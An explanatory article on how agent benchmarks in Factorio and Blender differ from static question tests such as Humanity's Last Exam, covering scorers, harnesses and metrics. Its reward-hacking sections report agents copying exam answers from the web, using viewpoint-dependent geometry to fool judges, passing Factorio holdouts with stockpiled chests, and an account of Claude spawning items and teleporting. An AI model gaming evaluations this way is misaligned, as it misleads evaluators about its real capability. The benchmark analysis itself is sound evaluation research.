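# How Testing AI Agents in Games and 3D Design Tools Differs from Testing Them with Questions

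## What changes when a model is tested by what it does instead of what it answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks have mostly been questions. In these tests, called static question benchmarks, the tester gives every model the same questions, compares each answer with one stored in advance, and reports the percentage that match.

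Other benchmarks have the model work inside a running program, such as the factory game Factorio or the 3D design tool Blender. The model acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. It may repeat this dozens or thousands of times, and its score depends on what it has built. A model working this way is called an agent, and the program is called its environment.

In Factorio, players build machines that mine raw materials such as iron ore and coal, smelt them and assemble them into increasingly complex goods, up to a rocket. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) connected the game to language models in *Factorio Learning Environment*. They chose it partly because its machines depend so heavily on one another. Even an electronic circuit, a common early product, takes ten or more machines working together, and one misplaced machine can jam the whole factory.

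Blender is a free, open-source program for making 3D models, scenes and animations. Artists mostly use it with a mouse, but it also accepts Python scripts, so a language model can operate it by writing code. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 223 commissions like those a designer might get, covering buildings, products, landscapes and scientific illustrations, and required an editable Blender project in return.

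### One question, from prompt to score

Humanity's Last Exam is a static benchmark of 2,500 hard questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it from the submissions of nearly 1,000 experts. One sample question is about a small paired bone that hummingbirds have in the sheet of tendon anchoring a tail muscle, and the model must answer with the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

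In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the model receives each question with an instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It replies once. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then receives the question, the reply and the stored answer. It is told to extract the final answer from the reply and judge, yes or no, whether it matches the stored one, without trying to solve the problem. A decimal can match an equivalent fraction. The benchmark score is the share of replies judged to match.

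Here o3-mini is an AI judge, a model that grades another model's work, though its task requires little judgment. The scorer is the whole procedure that turns a finished run into a number. This scorer ignores the explanation and uses the stated confidence only to measure separately whether models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. An answer of "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong number, a practice that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises in most evaluations.

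Such a scorer works because the organisers kept out questions it could not grade. The organisers told reviewers in their guidelines that "Give a proof of..." and "Explain why..." were usually bad questions and should be marked zero, because nobody could properly grade the replies against a key. The exam therefore left out much of what experts do.

### One task, step by step

An agent's task also begins with an instruction, but a loop follows. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Fang and colleagues use:

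a_t = π(x, o_1, …, o_t)

s_(t+1) = E(s_t, a_t)

The letter t stands for the step number. The task, x, is the instruction and anything that comes with it, such as a reference photograph. At step t, the agent receives the observation o_t and then takes the action a_t. The agent, π, is whatever turns the task and everything observed so far into the next action. The state, s_t, is everything in the environment at step t, whether or not the agent can see it. E is the rule that determines the environment's next state from its current state and the agent's action. The agent then receives an observation of the new state, and the loop repeats.

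Hopkins and colleagues give a short program that makes a good first action, a_1. It finds the nearest iron ore, places a mining drill there, puts a chest where the drill will drop its ore, checks that the drill is working, and prints a list of what is on the site. The Factorio server runs the program, and the map with the new drill and chest is the next state, s_2. The agent receives the printed list as its next observation, o_2. If the drill isn't running, the check fails and o_2 contains an error message instead, so the sensible next action, a_2, is to repair the problem. Otherwise, a_2 might be to place a furnace.

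The agent in this example sees only the parts of the state that it chose to print. What it knows can also go out of date. The variable in which it stored the drill describes the drill as it was when the agent asked for it, and the game has kept running since then.

The formula also assumes that the model can use every past observation. After a few hundred steps the full list becomes unwieldy, so Hopkins and colleagues replaced everything more than 32 steps old with a summary of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is called compaction. The software that does this is part of the harness, which is everything between the model and the environment: prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Strictly, then, π is a model plus a harness, and it is hard to say how much of a score comes from each.

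A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every action, observation and result. In the Factorio benchmark's open setting, a trajectory runs to 5,000 steps, and the score rises with the value of what the factory has produced. In BlenderWorld, judges inspect the finished project, partly against a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail requirements written for that task.

In the same notation the hummingbird question is a run with a single step, a_1 = π(x), and no E at all.

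| | Static question benchmark | Agent in an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the test | Independent items: a mistake on one leaves the next untouched | Dependent steps: each action changes the state from which later ones start |
| What the scorer examines | An answer, against a stored answer | Usually an end state, which a program measures or a judge assesses |
| Scale | Bounded, 0 to 100% | Sometimes unbounded (Factorio's open setting), sometimes not (BlenderWorld, 0 to 100) |
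| What earns the score | Mostly the model | The model together with its harness |
| Repeating the test | Cheap: another batch of single replies | Costly: every step of every run again |

When the steps of a task depend on each other, an agent can undo its own earlier work. On the harder Factorio tasks, Hopkins and colleagues saw agents make quick early progress and then stall or go backwards, often because they broke parts of the factory that already worked. Question tests cannot detect this kind of failure, because a wrong answer to one question does not affect the answers before it. Tasks whose outcome depends on many connected steps are called long-horizon tasks, and scoring well on them takes some ability to notice damage and repair it.

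The missing upper limit is deliberate. Hopkins and colleagues expect models to reach the maximum score on most agent benchmarks, just as they do on question benchmarks, because the tasks have a natural point of completion. "Build the largest factory possible" has no such point. A task is called open-ended if it has no single correct result or no upper limit on how well it can go. Most Blender commissions are scored out of 100, but they are open-ended because they have no single correct result. Two designers can furnish the same room differently and both do it well, so there is no stored answer to compare their work with.

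### Interaction, not pictures

A benchmark set in a game or 3D design tool can differ from a question test without being visual. In the version of the Factorio benchmark that Hopkins and colleagues built, the agent writes Python and reads printed text, and it never gets a picture of its factory. It still has to find out where things are, act on what it finds and deal with the consequences.

Question tests can also include images. About 14% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam come with one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts, some with images, that people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so this is a demanding test of vision. But the model replies once, to a picture someone else chose, and cannot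 move around the scene for a better view.

Some tests are both visual and interactive. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that relied on vision alone, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Blender agents can also render a scene, look at the image and revise the scene. Vision matters a great deal in both cases, but they are agent tests because what the agent sees next depends on what it did before.

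### What question tests do well, and how they wear out

Question tests are still useful. They are cheap, anyone with access to a model can rerun them, and every model faces the same items, so two scores are fairly easy to compare. The low cost also lets testers ask repeatedly, as Kelly and colleagues did with 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all four attempts in a family of related prompts had to succeed. Fang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, in a container with its own graphics processor, which gives little indication of how much the result would vary.

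The faults of question tests are well documented, partly because the tests are easy to inspect. One fault is that the stored answer may be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. The exam's own organisers had reported a much smaller problem, estimating that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of public questions. The organisers let a question's author argue back, while Zhai and colleagues passed a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity, but the gap is wide even allowing for that difference. It probably matters that the original reviewers did not have to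 check a solution in full if that would take them more than five minutes.

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can also end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones, or something close to them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, now gives 60% of the weight in its composite index to tests with private questions or held-out answers.

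Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam was a response to this problem, since leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general academic knowledge. In early 2025, the best score on the full exam was 8.0%, from OpenAI's o1. When *Why Language Models Hallucinate* came out that September, every reported score was still below 30%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since reached 64.7%, according to a web page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that restates the company's results.

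That rise is real, but the scores are not quite comparable. The organisers had admitted only questions that the models of the day failed (with a little leeway for lucky guesses on multiple choice), so the first scores were bound to be low. The model that scored 64.7% also used compaction and tools, including web search and code execution. Without tools, it scored 56.8%. A model taking the exam with tools works in a loop much as an agent does, although the scorer still checks only the final answer. Even a flawless model would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong, so 64.7% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

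Testers have already begun to drop or replace older question sets. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index because it considered the test saturated. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version, on which the top score was 68%. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods, now lists the original exam among its "legacy evaluations".

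### Reward hacking

A benchmark score is a proxy for something such as knowledge of anatomy or skill at building factories. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen on a question test if a model with web search finds a page that discusses the exam and copies the answer. In the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic blocked known pages of this kind, had another model read the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases as incorrect.

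In a question test, only the answer earns marks, so testers know roughly where to look for undeserved ones. In an environment, any action might raise the score, and nobody has a list of all the ways to raise it. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their production score "is affected by exploitation", and they also report a count of the new kinds of item and technology that the agent reached. Fang and colleagues kept their rubrics where the agents could not read them, to prevent what they call "rubric hacking". They still found agents using visual shortcuts, including geometry whose appearance depends on the viewpoint. If an object looks solid only from the front and the judge looks only from the front, the marks are undeserved, even if the agent did not intend to fool the judge and simply never checked the back.

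## How does the Factorio benchmark work, and what does its score count?

The Factorio Learning Environment connects a language model to an ordinary Factorio multiplayer server. At each step, the agent writes a Python program, which can do any calculation but can affect the game only through a fixed set of commands. The first version, which Hopkins and colleagues released in March 2025, had 23 commands. Ten of them look up information, such as the position of the nearest coal or the contents of a chest. The rest are actions such as walking somewhere, crafting an item, placing a machine, setting its recipe or adding fuel. An interpreter runs the program and sends each command to the server, which carries it out and returns the result for the rest of the program to use. Variables and functions carry over between steps, so an agent can write a function for building a smelter once and call it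 again later.

The agent can connect two machines with a single command that names them and the kind of part to use: conveyor belt, pipe or power line. The server then finds a route and lays every piece, though the agent has to leave room for the connection.

An impossible command, such as placing a furnace on top of a drill, stops the program with an error. Everything the program did before that line remains in place, including any machines it built, and the next program has to start from there.

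The commands also make the agent follow the game's rules, such as placing a machine only if it is carrying one. The blog post *claude plays factorio* (2026), an amateur's account of connecting Claude to the game, describes what happened without such limits. Claude wrote scripts in Lua, Factorio's scripting language, that teleported the player instead of walking. When mining did not work as it expected, it created the items in its inventory. A count of goods produced under those conditions would not measure how well an agent builds factories.

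### Lab-play

In the benchmark's lab-play setting, the agent gets a small prepared map, a kit of parts and one product to make. The first version has 24 of these tasks, covering 21 solid goods and three fluids. The easiest, mining iron ore, takes at most two machines. The hardest takes close to 100 machines to make an advanced science pack, which laboratories use up to research new technology.

In lab-play, the agent always starts with the same large kit, which includes 50 electric mining drills, 500 pieces of belt, ten electric furnaces, ten assembling machines and equipment for oil. All technologies are already available. Lab-play therefore skips the long process of getting a first drill from nothing and tests whether the agent can arrange good equipment into a working factory.

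The target is 16 a minute for every solid good and 250 a minute for fluids. Hopkins and colleagues derived the fluid target from the game's prices. Iron ore is worth 3.1 and crude oil 0.2, and 16 × 3.1 / 0.2 = 248, which they rounded up to 250. Iron ore and the advanced science pack have the same target, so a task is harder when it involves more ingredients and intermediate products.

A run lasts 128 steps. After each step, the agent must leave the factory alone for 60 seconds of game time, known as the holdout, while the scorer measures what the factory makes. If production reaches the target in any holdout, the agent passes, regardless of what happens to the factory afterwards.

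The position paper *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) argues for tests of this kind because static benchmarks miss the skills needed to build changing systems, such as weighing uncertain trade-offs and adapting before problems occur. By that standard, a pass in lab-play should mean the agent has designed a production line that can run without it.

### Sixteen gears a minute

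In an example that Hopkins and colleagues published with version 0.3 of the software, an agent builds a factory for iron gears. Each gear takes two iron plates, and each plate takes one piece of ore, so making 16 gears a minute requires 32 pieces of ore. An electric drill mines 30 a minute, enough for only 15 gears, so the agent places two drills. An assembling machine can make 90 gears a minute, so one is enough.

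The agent first sets up electricity. It puts a pump by the water, connects it to a boiler and a steam engine, waits five seconds and checks that the engine has energy. Then it places the two drills on the ore, each with its own furnace, and sets up the assembling machine some distance away. The furnaces are now filling chests with plates, but nothing is carrying the plates to the assembling machine.

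The agent needs several attempts to join the two halves. Chests are standing where the belts need to go, so the agent takes 351 plates out of each and removes the chests. That program still ends in an error because another chest, next to the assembler, is also in the way. The agent removes it, lays the belts and refuels the boiler, and the factory reaches its target.

### Passing with a full chest

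If the agent had given up on the belts, it could have carried the plates from one of those chests to the chest at the assembler and waited for the test. The calculation that follows is illustrative, and Hopkins and colleagues do not report a run that went exactly this way.

A chest of 351 plates is enough for 175 gears. At 16 gears a minute, that is about 11 minutes of output without any drill needing to mine. Even if the assembler ran at its full speed of 90 gears a minute, the chest would last nearly two minutes. The test lasts only 60 seconds, so 32 plates are enough for the agent to pass.

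During the one-minute holdout, an agent can't feed the machine by hand or make the gears itself. But a minute of steady output doesn't show whether the plates are coming from a mine or from a stockpile that is about to run out.

This problem affects real results. In their account of version 0.3, Hopkins and colleagues report that many successful agents relied on partly manual methods for the more complex products. The agents carried materials themselves and used chests as buffers to store items between production stages, instead of building the connections that would have made the factory automatic. The holdout was meant to reduce the effect of buffers on the measurement. The researchers also propose raising the targets until carrying materials by hand can't keep up.

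Higher targets would help, but perhaps less than expected. At 160 gears a minute, ten times the present target, the factory would use 320 plates a minute, so a chest of 351 plates would last 66 seconds and the factory would still pass. Higher targets would probably work better for complicated products, because the agent would have to stockpile several ingredients and keep all of them topped up. A more direct check would compare how many plates the factory makes during the test with how many it uses, both of which Factorio already counts. The check would need some tolerance, because some sound factories produce in bursts and would otherwise fail by a little.

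Using a chest this way may not be reward hacking, since buffers are a normal part of factory design and the kit includes ten wooden chests. An agent that carries plates because it can't get a belt to work is not necessarily exploiting the test. In March 2025 Hopkins and colleagues had seen no direct examples of reward hacking, though agents occasionally triggered a reset of the game. They had put little pressure on the agents to find exploits, and they warned anyone training agents on the environment to watch for them. Such training would reward a model as much for a full chest as for a working belt.

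### Production score and milestones

In open-play, the agent must build the largest factory it can, starting on a newly generated map with no equipment. Its production score depends on a value assigned to every item in the game.

Raw materials have fixed prices: 3.1 for iron ore, 3.6 for copper ore, 3.0 for coal, 2.4 for stone and 8.2 for uranium ore. Every other price follows from the recipes. In slightly simplified notation, the rule from the paper's appendix is:

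V(i) = the lowest value, over all recipes r that make item i, of m_r × B_r + E_r

m_r = 1.025^(n_r − 2)

E_r = ln(e_r + 1) × √B_r

Here V(i) is the price of item i, and B_r is the total price of the ingredients in recipe r. The multiplier m_r depends on n_r, the number of different ingredients, and makes products with many ingredients worth slightly more. E_r accounts for the effort of making the item and depends on e_r, the energy the recipe requires.

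The production score at time t is then:

PS(t) = Σ_i V(i) × (P_i(t) − C_i(t))

P_i is the number of items of type i that the agent has produced so far, and C_i is the number it has used up. If the score didn't subtract C_i, a gear would count three times, once as ore, once as plates and once as a gear.

Most of an iron gear's value comes from mining and smelting. The calculation here is again illustrative and takes e_r to be the recipe's crafting time in seconds, which is 3.2 for a plate and 0.5 for a gear. Two pieces of ore are worth 6.2, the two plates smelted from them are worth 11.1, and the gear made from those plates is worth 12.2. Mining therefore earns about half of the gear's value and smelting another 40%. The assembling machine, which was the hard part to connect in the lab-play example, adds only about 9%.

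Hopkins and colleagues expect the prices to encourage sophisticated factories, since complex goods are worth more. This works to some extent. One lab-play factory turned raw materials worth 224 into plastic bars, and its score rose to 352. But the bonus for complexity is small, about 10% for an item with six different ingredients, so an agent can score very well by only mining and smelting on a large enough scale.

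The score also doesn't depend on how an item was made or what happens to it afterward. A gear that the player makes by hand counts as much as one from an assembly line, and a plate that stays in a chest forever counts as much as one on a belt. Because the score is cumulative, if the factory jams at step 2,000, the score mostly stops rising but the agent keeps what it had. Buffering can cause a false pass in lab-play but not in open-play, because the production score doesn't measure whether the factory is still running.

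Hopkins and colleagues separately count new items and technologies, which they call milestones. Each counts only once, so making more inserters (small robotic arms that move goods between machines) after the first does not raise the count.

In the first open-play runs, two models with very different production scores reached nearly the same number of milestones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median production score of 293,206, more than five times the 54,998 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Those scores equal the value of about 95,000 and 18,000 pieces of unused iron ore. Claude reached 28 milestones and Llama reached 26.

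The models differed mostly in how much they produced. Llama made almost as many kinds of thing as Claude, but it never developed a production line of more than three machines and parts, and it had trouble expanding what it had. Claude put some of its output into research, which unlocked electric mining drills around step 3,000. Its score then climbed from about 200,000 to 300,000. Unlocking and building the drill adds a couple of milestones at most, but a third of Claude's final score came after it.

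Research initially lowers an agent's production score, because laboratories use up science packs and whatever an agent uses up is subtracted from its score. Research raises the score overall only if the new machines it unlocks produce more value than it used up, possibly hundreds of steps later. Of the six models in the first test, only Claude consistently invested in research.

A milestone count alone would not have shown most of the difference between Claude and Llama. Someone who saw only the production score might have supposed that Claude was making far more advanced goods, when the two agents made a similar range of products. Neither agent managed to automate electronic circuits in open-play.

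### The first results

In the first version of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest lab-play success rate of the six models, at 21.9%. It passed about 21 of 96 attempts, with four attempts at each of 24 tasks, and the passes came from only seven tasks. A later version of the paper, which Hopkins and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, has 33 lab-play tasks in three settings, so percentages from the two versions are not directly comparable.

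The figures below are all from the first version. They include the share of each model's programs that ended in an error.

| Model | Lab-play success | Programs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 31.6% |

Claude, the best model, had the most errors. About 43% of the lines in its programs printed something, so it seems to have worked by trying things and looking at the result. GPT-4o printed much less and wrote far more checks into its code. An error uses up a step and may leave unfinished work behind, but the agent also learns something from it. Even in successful lab-play runs, 56% of steps produced an error.

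What the agent did next mattered more. In one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time. GPT-4o mini gave up twice. In one case, after looking for stone and other resources in places that had none, it concluded that the map contained no resources, asked for a reset, and then repeated the request 234 times until the run ended.

Hopkins and colleagues trace the agents' habit of breaking working factories to how the agents looked for faults. When output was too low, an agent would typically check whether each machine was running, but seldom whether the machines were connected in the right order. If every drill and furnace is working but a belt leads to the wrong place, the agent finds nothing wrong when it checks each machine, and it tries to repair something that was fine.

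Many of the original mistakes were spatial. Agents put machines too close together or on top of each other, left no room for belts, or pointed inserters the wrong way. They struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had over three ingredients.

Planning was also a weakness in open-play. Gemini 2 Flash spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. It could build simple automatic factories in lab-play, where the task named the product, but it rarely tried to when it had to choose its own goals.

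The Factorio benchmark has no proper human baseline. Hopkins and colleagues did better than the agents when they played for the same amount of game time, and they checked that every lab-play task was possible. But they were not sure a person could launch a rocket in a reasonable time using only Python commands.

### Two later versions

*Multi-Agent Factorio* (May 2025), the release notes for version 0.2 of the Factorio Learning Environment, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 29.1% in lab-play. It also reports a test of backtracking, a remedy for the half-finished factories that failed programs leave behind. When a program ended in an error, the software restored the game to its state before the program started and let the agent rewrite the program, until it ran without error or the agent used up its attempts. With backtracking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 21.9% to 28.1%.

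The model was the same, so the six points came from the harness. The gain suggests that broken states caused a fair number of failures. But backtracking also makes the task easier, because the agent no longer has to repair its own mistakes, and an engineer can't restore a real factory to an earlier state.

Version 0.3 tested the strongest models of September 2025 and dropped the backtracking. For the first time, models completed some tasks in the harder half, where products can depend on more than a dozen ingredients. Open-source models had caught up with the best results from May and could automate electronic circuits, steel, sulfur and plastic. Among the leading developers' models, Claude ranked first, followed by GPT, Gemini and Grok.

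These results do not continue the series from 21.9% to 29.1%. Hopkins and colleagues analysed errors in runs of 64 steps instead of 128, and the main chart shows whether a model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, which is more lenient than an average over runs.

Grok 4 got an error on 40.9% of its steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27.3%, GPT-5 on 25.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 23.0%. This time, the models with fewer errors ranked higher. Errors became more frequent in the middle of a run, as the factories grew more complicated. GPT-5 tended to recover from them, while Grok 4 often fell into the same sort of loop as GPT-4o had.

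Hopkins and colleagues sorted the errors by type:

- Syntactic errors are programs that are not valid Python. They made up 21% of GPT-5's errors and 17% of Grok 4's, which is surprising for models that do so well on programming tests. Claude Opus 4.1 had none.
- Misunderstandings of the commands made up between 12% and 17% of the errors of every model except Claude.
- Pragmatic errors are reasonable commands that don't fit the actual situation, because the agent is wrong about the state of the game. They made up 97.7% of Claude's errors.

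That last figure makes Claude look worse than it was, because it is a share of Claude's errors and Claude made hardly any of the other kinds. About 22% of all Claude's steps had pragmatic errors. For GPT-5, the share would be about 16% if the rest of its errors were pragmatic. So GPT-5 may have lost track of the game less often than Claude and still ranked below it. This may be because an agent attempting a more ambitious factory has more chances to be wrong about where things are, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

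Although agents could write their own routines, only Gemini 2.5 Pro commonly did. The others kept placing machines one command at a time, which works for a gear factory but is very slow for a factory with a hundred machines. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that, by human standards, the models were "shockingly bad at playing Factorio", although they had improved steadily over the year.

Hopkins and colleagues have since released version 0.4.3 of the Factorio Learning Environment. Its leaderboard accepts results from anyone and records production score, milestones, the number of lab-play tasks completed and the most complex item made. But the most informative evidence from 2026 comes from people who connected newer models to the game in their own way.

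### A rocket, partly by hand

Some of it shows the old difficulties continuing. *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), a follow-up to the amateur's post about teleporting, describes an hour spent trying to get Claude to place two drills on a coal patch so that each would feed the other, a standard early design. Claude kept leaving a gap of two tiles between them, probably because it fuelled the first drill as soon as it had placed it, and the drill then dropped a piece of coal where the second one had to go. A person usually works this out quickly, but Claude needed the explanation several times.

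Claude's layout was correct when Claude planned it, but its own first action made the layout impossible. The apparent geometry problem was therefore at least partly a problem with state.

By October the best models could get much further. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket, the traditional goal of the game, after 13.5 hours of game time. Sol worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a low thinking level. Earlier attempts with GPT-5.5 had suffered because that model did not use conveyor belts at all. Madden had meant to stop this run after blue science, a stage around the middle of the game, but continued because Sol was doing so well.

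The run had no enemies, which normally attack the factory as it grows. Otherwise, Sol played under a human player's restrictions. Like the agents in the Factorio Learning Environment, it wrote Python, but it used Madden's own library, which limited how far the player could reach and hid unexplored parts of the map.

Late in the game, Sol struggled to expand its factory. It failed to connect some of the production systems that the rocket needed, so it repeatedly carried supplies between areas. Madden says that the launch was possible only because of this manual work. Hopkins and colleagues saw the same behaviour in version 0.3, on a much smaller scale and in a much weaker model.

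Sol's rocket launch is still a real achievement, since Factorio allows players to carry goods, and keeping a half-connected factory supplied for hours takes a good deal of planning and memory. The run is strong evidence that a model can play the game through to a launch, but weaker evidence that a model can design a large factory that runs by itself. The benchmark's own measures would do little to distinguish the two, because goods that Sol carried would add as much to a production score as goods that arrived by belt, and the rocket would count as the same milestone either way.

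The run is also not comparable with the March 2025 score of 293,206, because Madden used a different library and did not limit Sol to 5,000 steps, and because this was a single successful run, whereas Hopkins and colleagues reported the median of eight. However, Madden's software did record production statistics throughout the game, and the pricing rule would convert them into a production score if the matching consumption figures were available.

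## How is a 3D scene scored when there is a target to match?

Unlike Factorio, which counts what a factory produces, Blender has no built-in measure of how good a scene is, so a benchmark has to supply one. This is easiest when a correct version of the scene already exists. The agent tries to reproduce that target, and the benchmark measures how far the result is from it.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BlenderGym*, built 245 tasks of this kind by hand. Each has a start scene and a goal scene that differ in a specific way: the ball should be in the basket, say, or the top light should be blue. A Python script produces each scene. The model receives the start script and pictures of both scenes, and it has to edit the script until the result looks like the goal. There are five kinds of edit:

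- Blend shapes (75 tasks) are sliders that change an object's form, such as the size of a ball or the height of a plant.
- Geometry (50 tasks) means changing the code that generates a shape, for example to give a surface finer subdivisions.
- Placement (40 tasks) means moving objects.
- Lighting (40 tasks) covers the colour, strength, position and direction of lights. Some lights are outside the picture, and the model has to infer them from shadows.
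- Material (40 tasks) means changing a surface, for example from black stone to white snow.

### Proposing and selecting edits

In the harness that Gu and colleagues used, a model first acts as a "brainstormer", naming the most obvious difference between the pictures and suggesting which lines of the script to change. It then acts as a code editor and makes the change. It does this four times independently, producing four candidate scripts. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as a verifier. It compares the candidates' pictures two at a time and keeps whichever is closer to the goal, until one is left. The winner becomes the starting point for the next round, and the winner of the third round is the final answer.

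The verifier guides the search but is not used to compute the score. It was not very reliable. When 50 people judged the same pairs of pictures, they agreed with one another 79% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with them 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Qwen2-VL tended to choose whichever picture came second. Repeating the selection in shuffled order helped. With enough repeats, the small open model InternVL2-8B picked better edits than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with few or no repeats.

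Better selection can't help if every candidate is wrong. In one task, matching the target required shrinking the ball, closing the cupboard and enlarging the painting. GPT-4o instead listed the television's size as the most obvious difference and shrank the television.

### Photometric loss

Photometric loss compares two pictures pixel by pixel. In the form that *VETR* (2026), a later agent tested on BlenderGym, uses, it is the mean squared difference:

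PL = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²

Here p_i is a pixel value in the agent's picture and q_i is the matching value in the goal picture, both between 0 and 1. N is the number of values in each picture, three per pixel in a colour image.

Suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels. The floor has a brightness of 0.2, and a ball with a brightness of 0.8 covers 100 pixels. If the agent puts the ball somewhere that doesn't overlap its correct position, 100 pixels lack a ball and another 100 wrongly show one. The loss is 200 × 0.6² / 10,000 = 0.0072. If the agent deletes the ball, only 100 pixels are wrong and the loss is 0.0036, so the scene with no ball gets a better score. The loss is also the same whether the misplaced ball is just beside the correct position or across the room.

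Suppose the agent gets everything right except that the whole picture is 0.1 too bright. The loss is 0.1² = 0.01, the highest of the three, although a person might not notice the difference without seeing the pictures side by side.

### Negative CLIP score

CLIP is a neural network, trained on images and their captions, that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing roughly what is in it. The negative CLIP score is:

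N-CLIP = 1 − cos(f(p), f(q))

where f(p) and f(q) are the lists for the two pictures and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. With two numbers instead of hundreds, a goal of (0.8, 0.6) and a result of (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so N-CLIP is 0.04.

N-CLIP should respond more than photometric loss does to a missing ball, and less to which pixels the ball covers. But it may hardly change if the ball is on the wrong side of a basket, because the picture still contains a ball, a basket and a room. A person would see that mistake at once. This fits the BlenderGym results on placement tasks, where GPT-4o's photometric loss was 28 times that of human users but its N-CLIP was only 2.3 times theirs.

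A slightly warmer light can change N-CLIP a good deal even if a person would call the scene the same. The supplement to *BlenderGym* notes that lighting and material tasks have higher values on both photometric loss and N-CLIP because colour changes affect so much of the picture. The two measures can also rank edits differently. In a task requiring soft pink light, Claude 3 Haiku had the lower photometric loss and GPT-4 Turbo the lower N-CLIP.

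### Chamfer distance

Chamfer distance ignores pictures and compares the objects themselves. The scorer takes points from the surfaces of both, finds each point's nearest neighbour in the other set, and averages the gaps. Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, square the gaps:

CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ_p min_q ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_q min_p ‖p − q‖²

P is the set of points on the target, and Q is the set on the agent's object. Suppose P has three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, and Q has points at 0, 1 and 4. The first average is the mean squared distance from each point in P to the nearest point in Q. The points at 0 and 1 match exactly and the point at 2 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so this average is 1/3. The second average measures the same thing from Q to P. The point at 4 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, which gives a squared distance of 4 and an average of 4/3.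 The total is about 1.67.

If the agent leaves out the last point, the first average is still 1/3 and the second is zero. The total error is therefore 0.33 for a missing part and 1.67 for a misplaced one, the same bias as in photometric loss. The bias would be worse without the first average, because a missing part would then add no error.

Chamfer distance doesn't measure colour, so a red chair that should have been green gets a perfect score. Gu and colleagues therefore left it out of the lighting and material tasks. A hairline gap between a table and its leg also barely changes the score, though a person who zooms in will see that the table is broken. But the metric does count hidden surfaces, so an agent that leaves out the shelves inside a closed cupboard can lose marks even though nobody will see them.

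None of the three measures covers whether a scene is physically possible. In one example from the BlenderGym supplement, the ball should go in the centre of the basket. Qwen2-VL left it stuck unnaturally on the basket, while MiniCPM-V put it outside. Qwen2-VL scored better on both photometric loss (8.4 against 11.0, in thousandths) and Chamfer distance (6.1 against 7.4), but Gu and colleagues consider MiniCPM-V's edit superior because it obeys the laws of physics. That is debatable, since neither ball is in the basket and Qwen2-VL's is closer, but an artist would probably want to know that Qwen2-VL's ball is in an impossible position.

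### Choosing the camera views

The two image measures also depend on where the cameras are. For the 3D tasks, Gu and colleagues chose at least three views per scene by hand. One is usually a raised view that shows most of the objects and their arrangement, and every object appears in at least one view. The model receives two views that together show everything it has to change, and the scorer uses all the views.

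Holding back a view from the model helps catch edits that look right only from the angles it has seen, like the viewpoint tricks that Fang and colleagues found in BlenderWorld. But if no camera shows the back of a sofa, errors there do not affect photometric loss or N-CLIP.

### People against the models of 2024

Ten people with average Blender skills did about a fifth of the tasks. They had at most eight minutes per task, roughly the time a model took. The table compares their photometric loss, in thousandths, with the lowest loss among the 13 models.

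| Kind of edit | Best model | Human users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend shape | 9.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Placement | 10.9 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Geometry | 67.5 | 12.7 | 5 |
| Lighting | 24.1 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Material | 36.5 | 6.3 | 6 |

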